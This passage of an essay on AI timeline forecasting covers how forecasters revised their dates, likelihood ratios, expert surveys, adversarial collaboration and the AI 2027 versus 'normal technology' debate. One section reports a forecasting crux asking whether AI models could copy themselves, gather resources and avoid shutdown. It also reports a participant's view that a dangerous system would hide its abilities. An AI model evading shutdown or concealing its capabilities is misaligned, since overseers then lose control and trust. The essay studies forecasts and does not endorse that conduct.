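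FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a wider group of 13 people, the forecasting community on the website Metaculus, and FutureSearch itself. Each had published at least two forecasts for roughly the same milestone, when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. From 2023 to early 2025, most moved their forecasts earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu was among the exceptions. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

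Most of these forecasters therefore updated in the same direction, apart from Todd in 2025 and the early exceptions, as one would expect if they agree about which way the evidence points. They may still disagree about how strong it is. FutureSearch admits that its shared definition fits some of them only loosely. It also chose people who publish and revise precise dates, and they may respond more to evidence than most commentators do.

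Large surveys include people who don't revise forecasts for a living, but their results depend heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the similar-sounding milestone of all occupations becoming fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The corresponding dates in the previous year's survey were 2060 and 2164, but only 738 people took part in it, so some of the change may have come from asking different people.

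The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the round held that April and May, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050. The definition of AGI is also demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

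In November 2023 Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by 2027, 20 years before the date the surveyed researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task. In April 2026 his median for AI that matches top experts was about mid-2029, some 21 years earlier than that of the panel's experts. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the gap between Kokotajlo and the wider field narrowed as his gap with Lifland did.

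The panel's median forecast for AGI gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That range shows a typical expert's uncertainty, not how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

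The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered one question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, so changes in membership can't explain changes in the results. They predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Of all respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. Some of these larger changes may be real updates in opposite directions, but others may be noise.

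The same panel also illustrates how people can agree about the near future and disagree further out. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, all three groups gave medians between three and three and a half hours. For tasks of eight hours, the superforecasters' median date was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. An Anthropic model passed three hours before the survey closed.

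By late 2026 more experts had moved towards very short timelines. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The panel gave its figures in spring, before this report and METR's in November, so they may overstate the remaining gap between the field's timelines and Kokotajlo's.

### How much persistence shows

Disputes over AI timelines have lasted, at least between forecasters such as Kokotajlo and the wider field, but differing likelihoods are not the only possible explanation. People would also still disagree if their priors were far apart and the evidence was weak, if they meant different things by AGI, or if they read ambiguous releases as support for what they already believed.

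Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a dispute comes mainly from differing likelihoods. She gives such a dispute a 90% chance of lasting several years, and a dispute with any other cause an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so by the odds form of Bayes' rule, learning that the dispute has lasted that long raises her probability only to about 33%. These figures are invented, but the ratio would be large only if disputes with other causes usually ended quickly. The probability of an observer who starts at 1% rises slowly, which is a reason to doubt that such disputes usually end quickly.

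The direction in which people moved is more informative than the fact that they still disagree. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five types of expert and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, although many still disagreed about whether AGI would arrive before 2030. If they disagreed mainly about which way the evidence points, some groups should have lengthened their estimates while others shortened theirs. Priors that were far apart, or disagreement about how strong the evidence is, fit the pattern better. Most of the evidence was weak until about 2025, so distant priors alone could have kept a dispute going until then.

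Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between surveys' forecasts, since even a single survey produced dates 69 years apart depending on the definition. They explain less of the disagreement between people forecasting the same milestone. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt spelled out what Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" would mean and still disagreed with it, giving it a probability of about 6%.

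There is also direct evidence that people interpret the same measurements differently. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that people strongly disagree about how much to expect the growth of time horizons to speed up as AI improves, which can lead to vastly different forecasts. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen after several hypothetical results, and found significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply.

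A person's forecast after a hypothetical result doesn't isolate her likelihood ratio, because it also depends on her prior. Two people could give very different forecasts and still agree completely about what the result shows. Isolating the likelihood ratio also requires knowing what each person expected without the result.

The likelihood explanation is strongest when someone accepts a finding and explains why it would have been just as probable if the other side were right, as Tadepalli did with METR's finding. His reasons show what the two sides disagree about, which can't be learned from how long the disagreement lasts. Bias is harder to rule out, because a person who counts her prior twice will also reach a likelihood ratio that others reject.

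## Agreeing on likelihoods before a release

Observers who write down their likelihoods before a release can see exactly where they disagree. "Agreeing on likelihoods" can mean three things, and each solves a different problem.

Observers might agree only to publish their own likelihoods, without accepting each other's. After the release, anyone can check whether each observer updated as their figures implied, and whether each had allowed for some outcome that would count against their view, as the rule on expected posteriors requires. Observers who publish can still update in opposite directions, as Farah and George would have after the expensive win even if they had published all their figures. But each could have predicted the other's reaction, and would have had less reason to call it bias.

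Farah and George might go further and adopt the same likelihoods. If there are only two hypotheses, both must then update in the same direction, whatever their priors. Their figures don't need to be identical for this, as long as their likelihood ratios for each outcome fall on the same side of 1. This kind of agreement is the hardest to reach, because at least one of them has to be persuaded. If they averaged their figures instead, neither would believe the averages or have a reason to use them when the result came.

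Or they might keep their different likelihoods but agree on a later finding that would settle the assumption behind the difference. Farah and George could agree that costs count as falling if anyone repeats the result for a tenth of the price within a year. After the expensive win, Farah would be 95% sure that costs will fall by this test, and George would be 89% sure that they won't. They would still update in opposite directions on release day, but they would know when the dispute about costs would end and how each result would change their views.

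### How to write them down

The observers first agree on what the hypotheses mean. "Short timelines" has to refer to the same event and cut-off date for both of them, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder arriving before January 2030.

The observers then divide everything that might happen into outcomes that don't overlap. "The model wins the benchmark" is too vague, so they need to specify the version of the test, the score, the maximum cost, the number of attempts, the harness, the deadline and who runs it. GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and below 65% in the other. If two people had defined the outcome only as "a score above 90%", the one who expected it and the one who didn't could both have claimed to be right. The last outcome has to cover everything else, including the possibility that nobody runs the test.

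Next, each observer states how probable every outcome is if timelines are short, and again if they are long. The likelihoods in each set must add up to 1. An outcome can be improbable on both timelines, so its two likelihoods don't have to add up to 1.

Some people find it easier to say what they would believe after each outcome. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 participants for such forecasts in a 2023 project for the Forecasting Research Institute, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. For a typical participant's most informative question, the report gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that the answer to the question will be "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would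 raise it to 29.7%.

Bayes' rule turns these figures into likelihoods:

P(yes | catastrophe) = 0.2 × 0.062 / 0.25 ≈ 0.05

P(yes | no catastrophe) = 0.2 × 0.938 / 0.75 ≈ 0.25

Her likelihood ratio for a "yes" is therefore about 0.2. Calculating it requires her current estimate, her probability of a "yes", and her two conditional forecasts.

Finally, the observers calculate where each outcome would leave them, and look for outcomes that would move them in opposite directions.

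### An example with three outcomes

Suppose Lena gives short timelines a 60% probability and Max gives them 20%. A developer is about to release a model, and they agree on what would count as a cheap win on a benchmark, an expensive win and no win. Their likelihoods, which are invented, are as follows:

| | Cheap win | Expensive win | No win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, if timelines are short | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
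| Lena, if timelines are long | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Lena's likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| Max, if timelines are short | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Max, if timelines are long | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Max's likelihood ratio | 6 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The two observers disagree about almost every likelihood, but only an expensive win would move them in opposite directions. Both think a cheap win would favour short timelines and no win would favour long ones.

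| | Lena | Max | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| After a cheap win | 86% | 60% | 26 |
| After an expensive win | 67% | 6% | 61 |
| After no win | 33% | 13% | 20 |

Lena gives the three outcomes probabilities of 28%, 36% and 36%, and Max gives them 20%, 34% and 46%. Weighting each gap by these probabilities gives an expected gap of about 36 points by Lena's forecast and 35 by Max's. Both therefore expect the release to bring them slightly closer together on average, although each sees more than a one in three chance that they will end up much further apart.

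The table shows that Lena and Max should discuss why he thinks an expensive win would be so unlikely if timelines are short. Without this exercise, they might have argued about whether the model will win at all. If Max accepted all of Lena's likelihoods, an expensive win would raise his estimate to 25% instead of lowering it to 6%. The gap between them would still widen slightly, to 42 points, because her estimate would rise a little more than his. With the same likelihoods, they would agree on what the result means, but most of their original disagreement would remain.

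### Measuring what a question is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures to compare questions like these. Its "value of information" is the amount a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to another one. For timelines, with e standing for each possible outcome, it is

Σ P(e) × { P(S|e) × log[P(S|e) / P(S)] + P(L|e) × log[P(L|e) / P(L)] }

The part in curly brackets, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an outcome would shift her probabilities. It is the improvement she would then expect in her logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The sum weights each shift by how likely she thinks the outcome is, so a dramatic result that she considers almost impossible adds little to the value of information.

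With logarithms to base 10, the release is worth 0.043 to Lena and 0.048 to Max. Learning the truth about timelines would be worth 0.292 to her and 0.217 to him, which is the most either could gain, so the release is worth about 15% of the maximum to Lena and 22% to Max. Both percentages are high compared with the 2023 project, where the most informative question for a typical participant was worth only about 5% to 10% of the maximum. This suggests that real evidence is usually less decisive than Lena and Max's invented likelihoods imply.

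Lena expects Max to learn 0.062, which is the average of how far he would move after each outcome, weighted by her probabilities. Max himself expects 0.048. Her figure is higher because she thinks a cheap win, the outcome that would move him furthest, is more likely than he does. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that differences like this are an opportunity for a bet, since one side thinks the other is underestimating how surprised it will be.

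The "value of discrimination" is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities are p and q, the disagreement is

D = (p − q) × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))]

and the value of discrimination is D now minus the expected D after the answer. D adds what each person would gain in logarithmic score by switching to the other's probability if the other were right. A question with a positive value is a convergent crux, and one with a negative value is a divergent crux. A crux in general is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute.

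The two people usually disagree about how likely each answer is, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. In the report's example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. Alice gives "AI doom" a 60% probability either way. Bob gives it 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, or about 1% overall. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would fall to 0 if AGI arrives and rise to about 1.5 if it doesn't. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so the value of discrimination is about 0.5, which makes AGI a strongly convergent crux.

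However, that compromise hides how much the two forecasts differ. The disagreement will almost certainly disappear according to Alice's forecast but almost certainly grow according to Bob's, which puts the value of discrimination at about −0.24. Two people who use the measure to decide what to investigate should also calculate it separately with each person's probabilities.

Lena and Max's release has a value of discrimination of about −0.09. This calculation extends the compromise to three outcomes by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The value is negative, so the release is a divergent crux. Both expect the gap in percentage points to shrink, but D also depends on the ratio of their odds. Lena's odds on short timelines are six times Max's now, but would be 32 times his after an expensive win. If either of them adopted the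 other's likelihoods, the ratio would stay at six whatever happened, and the value of discrimination would be 0.05 or 0.08, depending on whose likelihoods they used.

The gap can reasonably be measured in either odds or percentage points. Odds are more useful when probabilities are tiny, as many of the sceptics' were in the 2023 project, because the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% looks negligible in percentage points. For timelines in the middle of the range, percentage points are easier to interpret and better show how differently two people should plan.

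The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* reports that questions for 2030 drawn from structured interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative about extinction risk as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That figure is based on the judgements of only eight superforecasters, but it is a reason to choose outcomes by how informative they would be, rather than use whichever benchmark is getting the most attention.

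### Bayesian adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people with opposed views design and carry out together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman started the practice in 2001, according to the introduction to his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. AI releases rarely offer the decisive experiment that such a project might seem to need, one whose result would force one side to give up.

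Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, argue for a broader approach that also uses studies that are informative but not definitive. The rivals express their theories as models that assign probabilities to results, and score all the models on a common measure of evidence. As results accumulate, anyone can follow how much support each theory has gained. The same tools help the rivals decide which study to run next.

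In Bayesian model comparison, the evidence for a model is the probability it assigned to the result that occurred. Here that is each observer's overall probability for the outcome, averaged over short and long timelines. A cheap win would favour Lena's model over Max's by a ratio of 1.4 (0.28 to 0.20), and no win would favour Max's by about 1.3. An expensive win would push them 61 points apart, but it would favour Lena's model by only 1.06 (0.36 to 0.34), so it would give an onlooker almost no evidence about which of them to believe.

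A later finding can distinguish between the two models much better. After their own expensive win, Farah puts the probability that costs will fall at 95%, and George puts it at about 11%. The likelihood ratio would be about 9 in favour of Farah's model if costs fall, and about 18 in favour of George's if they stay high. A Bayesian collaboration between them would therefore study prices next instead of waiting for another expensive win.

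The approach comes from the science of consciousness, where rival theories are often hard to compare. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun et al., 2025) compares three theories that an adversarial collaboration is testing, and a leading proponent of each theory helped write the paper. People who disagree about timelines could similarly write a joint account of what each side's view implies before they assign probabilities.

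Model comparison can show which observer forecasts releases better, but that observer may still be wrong about timelines. Someone might predict every benchmark score correctly but misjudge how quickly businesses will adopt the systems. The likelihood ratios are evidence about timelines only to the extent that the models' predictive success depends on their timeline assumptions.

### When the release doesn't fit the plan

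Something may happen that nobody listed. If the last outcome on the list is "anything else", the observers will have a likelihood for it, but that likelihood averages over very different events. For example, "no win" would cover both a developer that refuses to run the test and one that runs it and fails. The observers can split the category after the event, provided they publish their original update as well as the revised one.

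Even a listed outcome can be ambiguous. ARC Prize first estimated that o3's smaller run cost $20 per task, then changed the estimate to $200 and later to $27. If observers had set a limit of $100 per task, the same result would have met it under the first and third estimates but not the second. Observers can avoid this by setting the limit in tokens, or by naming the price list and the date they will use.

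Careful wording reduces such problems but doesn't remove them. One question in the 2023 project was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Partway through, the researchers had to clarify that AI drones in the war in Ukraine didn't count and that a fall in a company's market value wasn't "damage". When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the report on LessWrong, a reader was still confused about how several questions were defined.

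Naming a judge in advance helps. Another question asked whether an AI system would be "responsible" for solving one of several famous mathematics problems. A panel would decide whether prompts to an AI system had produced the key pieces of the solution. Such a panel would have to settle cases like the dispute over who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes proof.

No table can list every detail of a release in advance. The observers should update on the unlisted details too, using a further ratio for each. Suppose the model wins cheaply, and Max then learns that the developer trained it on similar puzzles. If he thinks such training, given a cheap win, is half as probable under short timelines as under long ones, his ratio falls from 6 to 3. To turn the cheap win into evidence for long timelines, he would have to argue that the ratio for the training is below one sixth. He may be right, but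 defending a specific and rather extreme figure is harder than saying that the training "changes everything".

Observers can't reuse their likelihoods for the next release, because a second company's success adds less evidence than the first's. They should state new likelihoods after each release, or agree beforehand on how much evidence a second success would add.

Observers may also revise their hypotheses after seeing the result. Suppose that after a cheap win, Max proposes a version of long timelines in which AI excels at puzzles but not at ordinary work. He says a cheap win was as likely under this version as under short timelines, at 60%. The idea may be correct, and he shouldn't ignore it just because he thought of it late, but he can't act as if he had expected a cheap win all along. If he would have given this version a quarter of his probability for long timelines before the release,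 the likelihood of a cheap win under long timelines is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225. His likelihood ratio in favor of short timelines then falls from 6 to about 2.7, and the cheap win raises his probability of short timelines to 40% instead of 60%.

The new hypothesis reduces his update but doesn't cancel it. The size of the reduction depends on the weight of one quarter, which he chose after seeing the result, so other people will reasonably want to see both the 60% that his original figures implied and the 40% he now prefers. The next release will be a fairer test of the hypothesis, because he can state in advance how likely it makes each result.

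### Strategic and vague answers

People may publish likelihoods that protect their position instead of the ones they believe. For example, a commentator could put every likelihood ratio close to 1 so that no result would require a change of mind, and these figures could still be consistent.

Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to be honest about how likely each outcome is, but it reveals less about their likelihoods under short and long timelines. Max's 34% for an expensive win is an average of 10% if timelines are short and 40% if they are long, weighted by his prior. Likelihoods of 50% and 30% would also have averaged 34%, and he could have adjusted his other likelihoods to leave all three forecasts unchanged. His score on release day would then have been the same, but an expensive win would have favoured short timelines instead of long ones. Nobody can test his likelihoods for short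 and long timelines separately until the milestone or the cut-off date arrives, and even then the evidence bears on only one of the two sets.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes "reciprocal scoring", in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements, for questions that are hard to score objectively. A group with no stake in the dispute could use it to estimate likelihoods for a release, and onlookers could compare Lena's and Max's figures with the group's. The method rewards forecasters for predicting their peers' answers, so it can't correct an error they all share. It is more useful for spotting figures that almost no neutral person would give, which Lena or Max should then have to explain.

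A harder problem is that some views are too vague to yield likelihoods. Someone who believes that present methods will "hit a wall" may have no idea what score to expect from a model before that happens. In the 2023 project, one participant said that his probabilities depended so much on who was judging and what counted that his forecast was "essentially meaningless".

Observers can often work out which way a result would move them from rough ranges of likelihoods. Suppose Max gives an expensive win a 5–20% chance if timelines are short and a 30–50% chance if they are long. His likelihood ratio is then between 0.1 and 0.67, which is below 1 throughout, so the result would move him towards long timelines. If Lena's ranges are 30–50% for short timelines and 20–40% for long ones, her ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 2.5. She doesn't yet know which way an expensive win should move her, so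 only Max has a firm view, even though the two had seemed to disagree firmly.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that conditional forecasts could make fuzzy models of the world more legible. Lena's attempt to narrow her range would be an example, because she would have to work out what she expects to happen to costs and might find that she had never considered it. If she still can't say whether her likelihood ratio is above or below 1, she has no grounds for later citing an expensive win as evidence for short timelines.

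## What happened when rivals stated their expectations in advance

People who disagree about AI have stated their expectations in advance in several exercises. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes the most thorough one, a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 participants. They argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not about when transformative AI would arrive. Someone can expect powerful AI soon and still think a catastrophe unlikely, so the project is evidence about how such exercises go rather than about timelines.

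### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven of the participants were "concerned" about AI and eleven were "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In odds, the concerned median was about 333 times the sceptical one at the start and about 208 times at the end. Discussion explains only part of this small convergence, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring.

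Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each camp's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier and larger tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either specialists or superforecasters.

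The camps also agreed that powerful AI would probably come this century. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

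### The best crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild".

A person's likelihood ratio for catastrophe against no catastrophe is her odds of catastrophe given this finding, divided by her original odds. The project's report gives both the median forecast in each camp, taken separately for each case, and the median update.

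| | Before | If METR makes the finding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, separate medians | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Concerned, median update | 22.9% | 30.5% | 1.5 |
| Sceptics, separate medians | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Sceptics, median update | 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 |

The median updates are the better guide, because separate medians can come from different people. By that measure the camps' ratios are 1.5 and 2.5, so both camps updated in the same direction but by different amounts. Using the separate medians makes the difference in size much larger, but both ratios are still on the same side of 1.

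Only the concerned participants disagreed about direction. Eight of them would become more worried and three less worried. Nine sceptics would become more worried, and two would not change their estimates. One concerned participant, under the alias Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%, dividing the odds by about 49. Ume thought that a dangerous system clever enough to pass such a test would probably be clever enough to hide its abilities, so a system that showed them openly was probably safe. Gus, a sceptic, would have gone from 0.5% to 5%, multiplying the odds by about 10, because the finding would mean that developers were building hard-to-control networks.

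Of the 121 possible pairs of one concerned participant and one sceptic, 27 would update in opposite directions if METR made the finding, and all 27 would move closer together. By conservation of expected evidence, those pairs will move further apart if METR never makes it.

Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that people may imagine different ways for a question to resolve "yes". Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming case, such as a system that resists a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may imagine a system that only technically meets the criteria. The two would then be giving likelihoods for different events while answering the same question.

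### Where the 5% comes from

The median pair were Yael, at 22.9%, and a sceptic called Blake, at 0.2%. The crux was expected to close about 5% of the 22.7-point gap between them, or roughly one percentage point. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would move much further than Blake, while a "no" would narrow it to about 19.

Yael gives a "yes" a 31.5% chance and Blake gives it 15%. The project's measure, the value of discrimination, uses a compromise of about 22%. With Yael's probability, the expected gap between their forecasts stays at 22.7 points, because conservation of expected evidence keeps her average forecast where it is now and Blake hardly moves whether the answer is yes or no. With Blake's probability, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points.

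The crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. If they had agreed on its probability, neither could have expected the answer to bring them noticeably closer in percentage points. A good crux for two people like this must involve a short-term prediction on which they differ, and the project found few that mattered much to both camps.

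The question each camp expected to shift its views most was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would not change their views at all.

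It may be reasonable to defer to experts you trust when they change their minds, since they have probably learned something. But this makes a poor shared test, because each side waits for a signal that the other ignores.

### Two readings of fast growth

The question closest to a timeline for transformative AI was whether world output in any year up to 2070 would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the groups' ranges did not overlap.

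On this question people disagreed about direction in both camps. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Two concerned participants show how far apart the readings were:

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the growth | 35% | 52% |
| Chance of catastrophe with it | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 13.9% | 19.8% |
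| Implied chance of catastrophe now | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 0.09 |

Vincent thought economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common, so he would see rapid growth as a warning. Stella had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she reasoned that growth meeting the definition would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

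A background assumption reverses which way the evidence points, much as beliefs about cost did for Farah and George. Part of the reversal comes from one condition in the question's wording. Vincent's and Stella's forecasts might have been closer together if they had covered growth from any AI, controlled or not. No one could see this until the two wrote down their conditional forecasts and their reasons.

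### What has happened since

Most of the project's questions run until 2030, but the question of whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematics problems seems to have been answered already. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. If a panel accepts one of the 2026 proofs as the AI's work, both camps will have been surprised, the concerned camp more so.

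By their own forecasts, neither group should change its view much in response to the proofs, even if the result is historic. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10% respectively. Without these conditional forecasts, an observer might have expected the proofs to change at least one group's view considerably.

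The Forecasting Research Institute also scored part of the earlier tournament, which had 169 participants, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The specialists did much better than the superforecasters on AI. They had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6% to the results that AI systems reached on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the four results were independent, which they certainly aren't, they would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

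Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risk. So far, short-term results are little help in deciding which long-term forecasts to trust. That may change as more AI questions come due, since some of the 38 were about other topics, such as bioweapons and carbon capture.

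### A workshop that could not find a disagreement

In July 2025, people with opposing views of AI's future met at a workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They included Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team and Sayash Kapoor from the "AI as normal technology" side. Larsen's team expected AI to transform the world within a decade. With the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, the two men spent two days looking for near-term questions on which their sides strongly disagreed.

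*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, sets out how much the two sides' predictions overlap. Both sides expected much the same for the years before 2029. They disagreed about when "strong AGI" would arrive, meaning a system that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. On the AI 2027 side, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had median estimates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. On the other side, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

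If two views assign the same probability to every outcome of the next few years, each release in those years has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. Supporters may still argue about each release, but that can't settle which view is right. A shared forecast also makes it easy for both sides to claim success.

The authors mostly agreed about what was likely or possible, so the statement does not quite describe that situation. They could still differ about what was unlikely. Suppose one view gives an early breakthrough a 10% chance and the other gives it 2%. Both sides can sincerely sign a statement that it probably won't happen. The likelihood ratio between the first view and the second is 5 if the breakthrough happens and 0.92 if it doesn't, which would barely change their relative odds.

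By late 2026 some of the shared expectations were in trouble:

| Shared expectation in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028 and possibly even on ARC-AGI-3 | Well on course: Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Already wrong if mathematics counts |
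| Automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Undecided, but the AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Holding so far |

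The expectation about discovery failed more than two years early. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, but most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, which is about as independent as anyone could have meant in 2025. The authors were more cautious about when AI would reach benchmark results. They all expected it to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years but called 2027 or 2028 only "possible", so a later date would not by itself contradict them.

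Because of these events, the *AI 2027* side no longer holds the forecasts it signed. Narayanan and Kapoor need not change their views, since they expect AI to be adopted slowly even if its capabilities improve quickly. The two sides may therefore have lost their common ground without getting any closer to a test they both accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They don't specify how large a speed-up would qualify, so both sides can still argue over whether METR's estimate is a step toward recursive self-improvement.

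The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* repeats two more concrete predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes the reasoning behind both. The forecasting prediction could be tested in a contest, since elections produce clear results. But neither prediction has a date, and if AI did outperform trained people at forecasting, that would weaken one argument in the *AI as Normal Technology* essay without showing that diffusion is fast.

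The joint statement ended by promising metrics that could distinguish the two futures early, but its authors don't appear to have published an agreed set by December 2026. The nearest substitute is a yearly forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a post written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. The survey tracks something like the *AI 2027* worldview, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. Testing both views would also require the other side's probabilities.

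A reader of the statement asked whether the *AI 2027* authors would expect a takeoff or something closer to normal technology if AI handled 60–70% of the work of AI research but people still supplied the ideas. Their answer, with a probability attached, would be more informative than another shared forecast of benchmark scores.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They found one near-term event on which their probabilities differed, though they bet no money on it. Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

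In February 2022 Christiano wrote on LessWrong what he would conclude if he lost. Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for having given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and he also expected to give more weight to a fast takeoff.

Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so he had stated a likelihood ratio of about 2 for his timeline as well. By conservation of expected evidence, no gold by 2025 should have lowered his estimate only to about 24%. He had therefore said publicly in advance that a win would change his estimate much more than a failure would.

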